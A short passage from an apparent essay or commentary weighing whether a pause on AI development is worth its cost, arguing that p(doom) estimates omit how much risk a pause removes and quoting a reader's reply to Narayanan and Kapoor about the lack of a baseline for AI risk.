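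The decision also depends on how much risk the pause would remove, which p(doom) does not measure. If the pause would remove only a fiftieth of the risk instead of a quarter, it would save 32 million lives at a risk of 20% and still lose 100 million. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but that AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.
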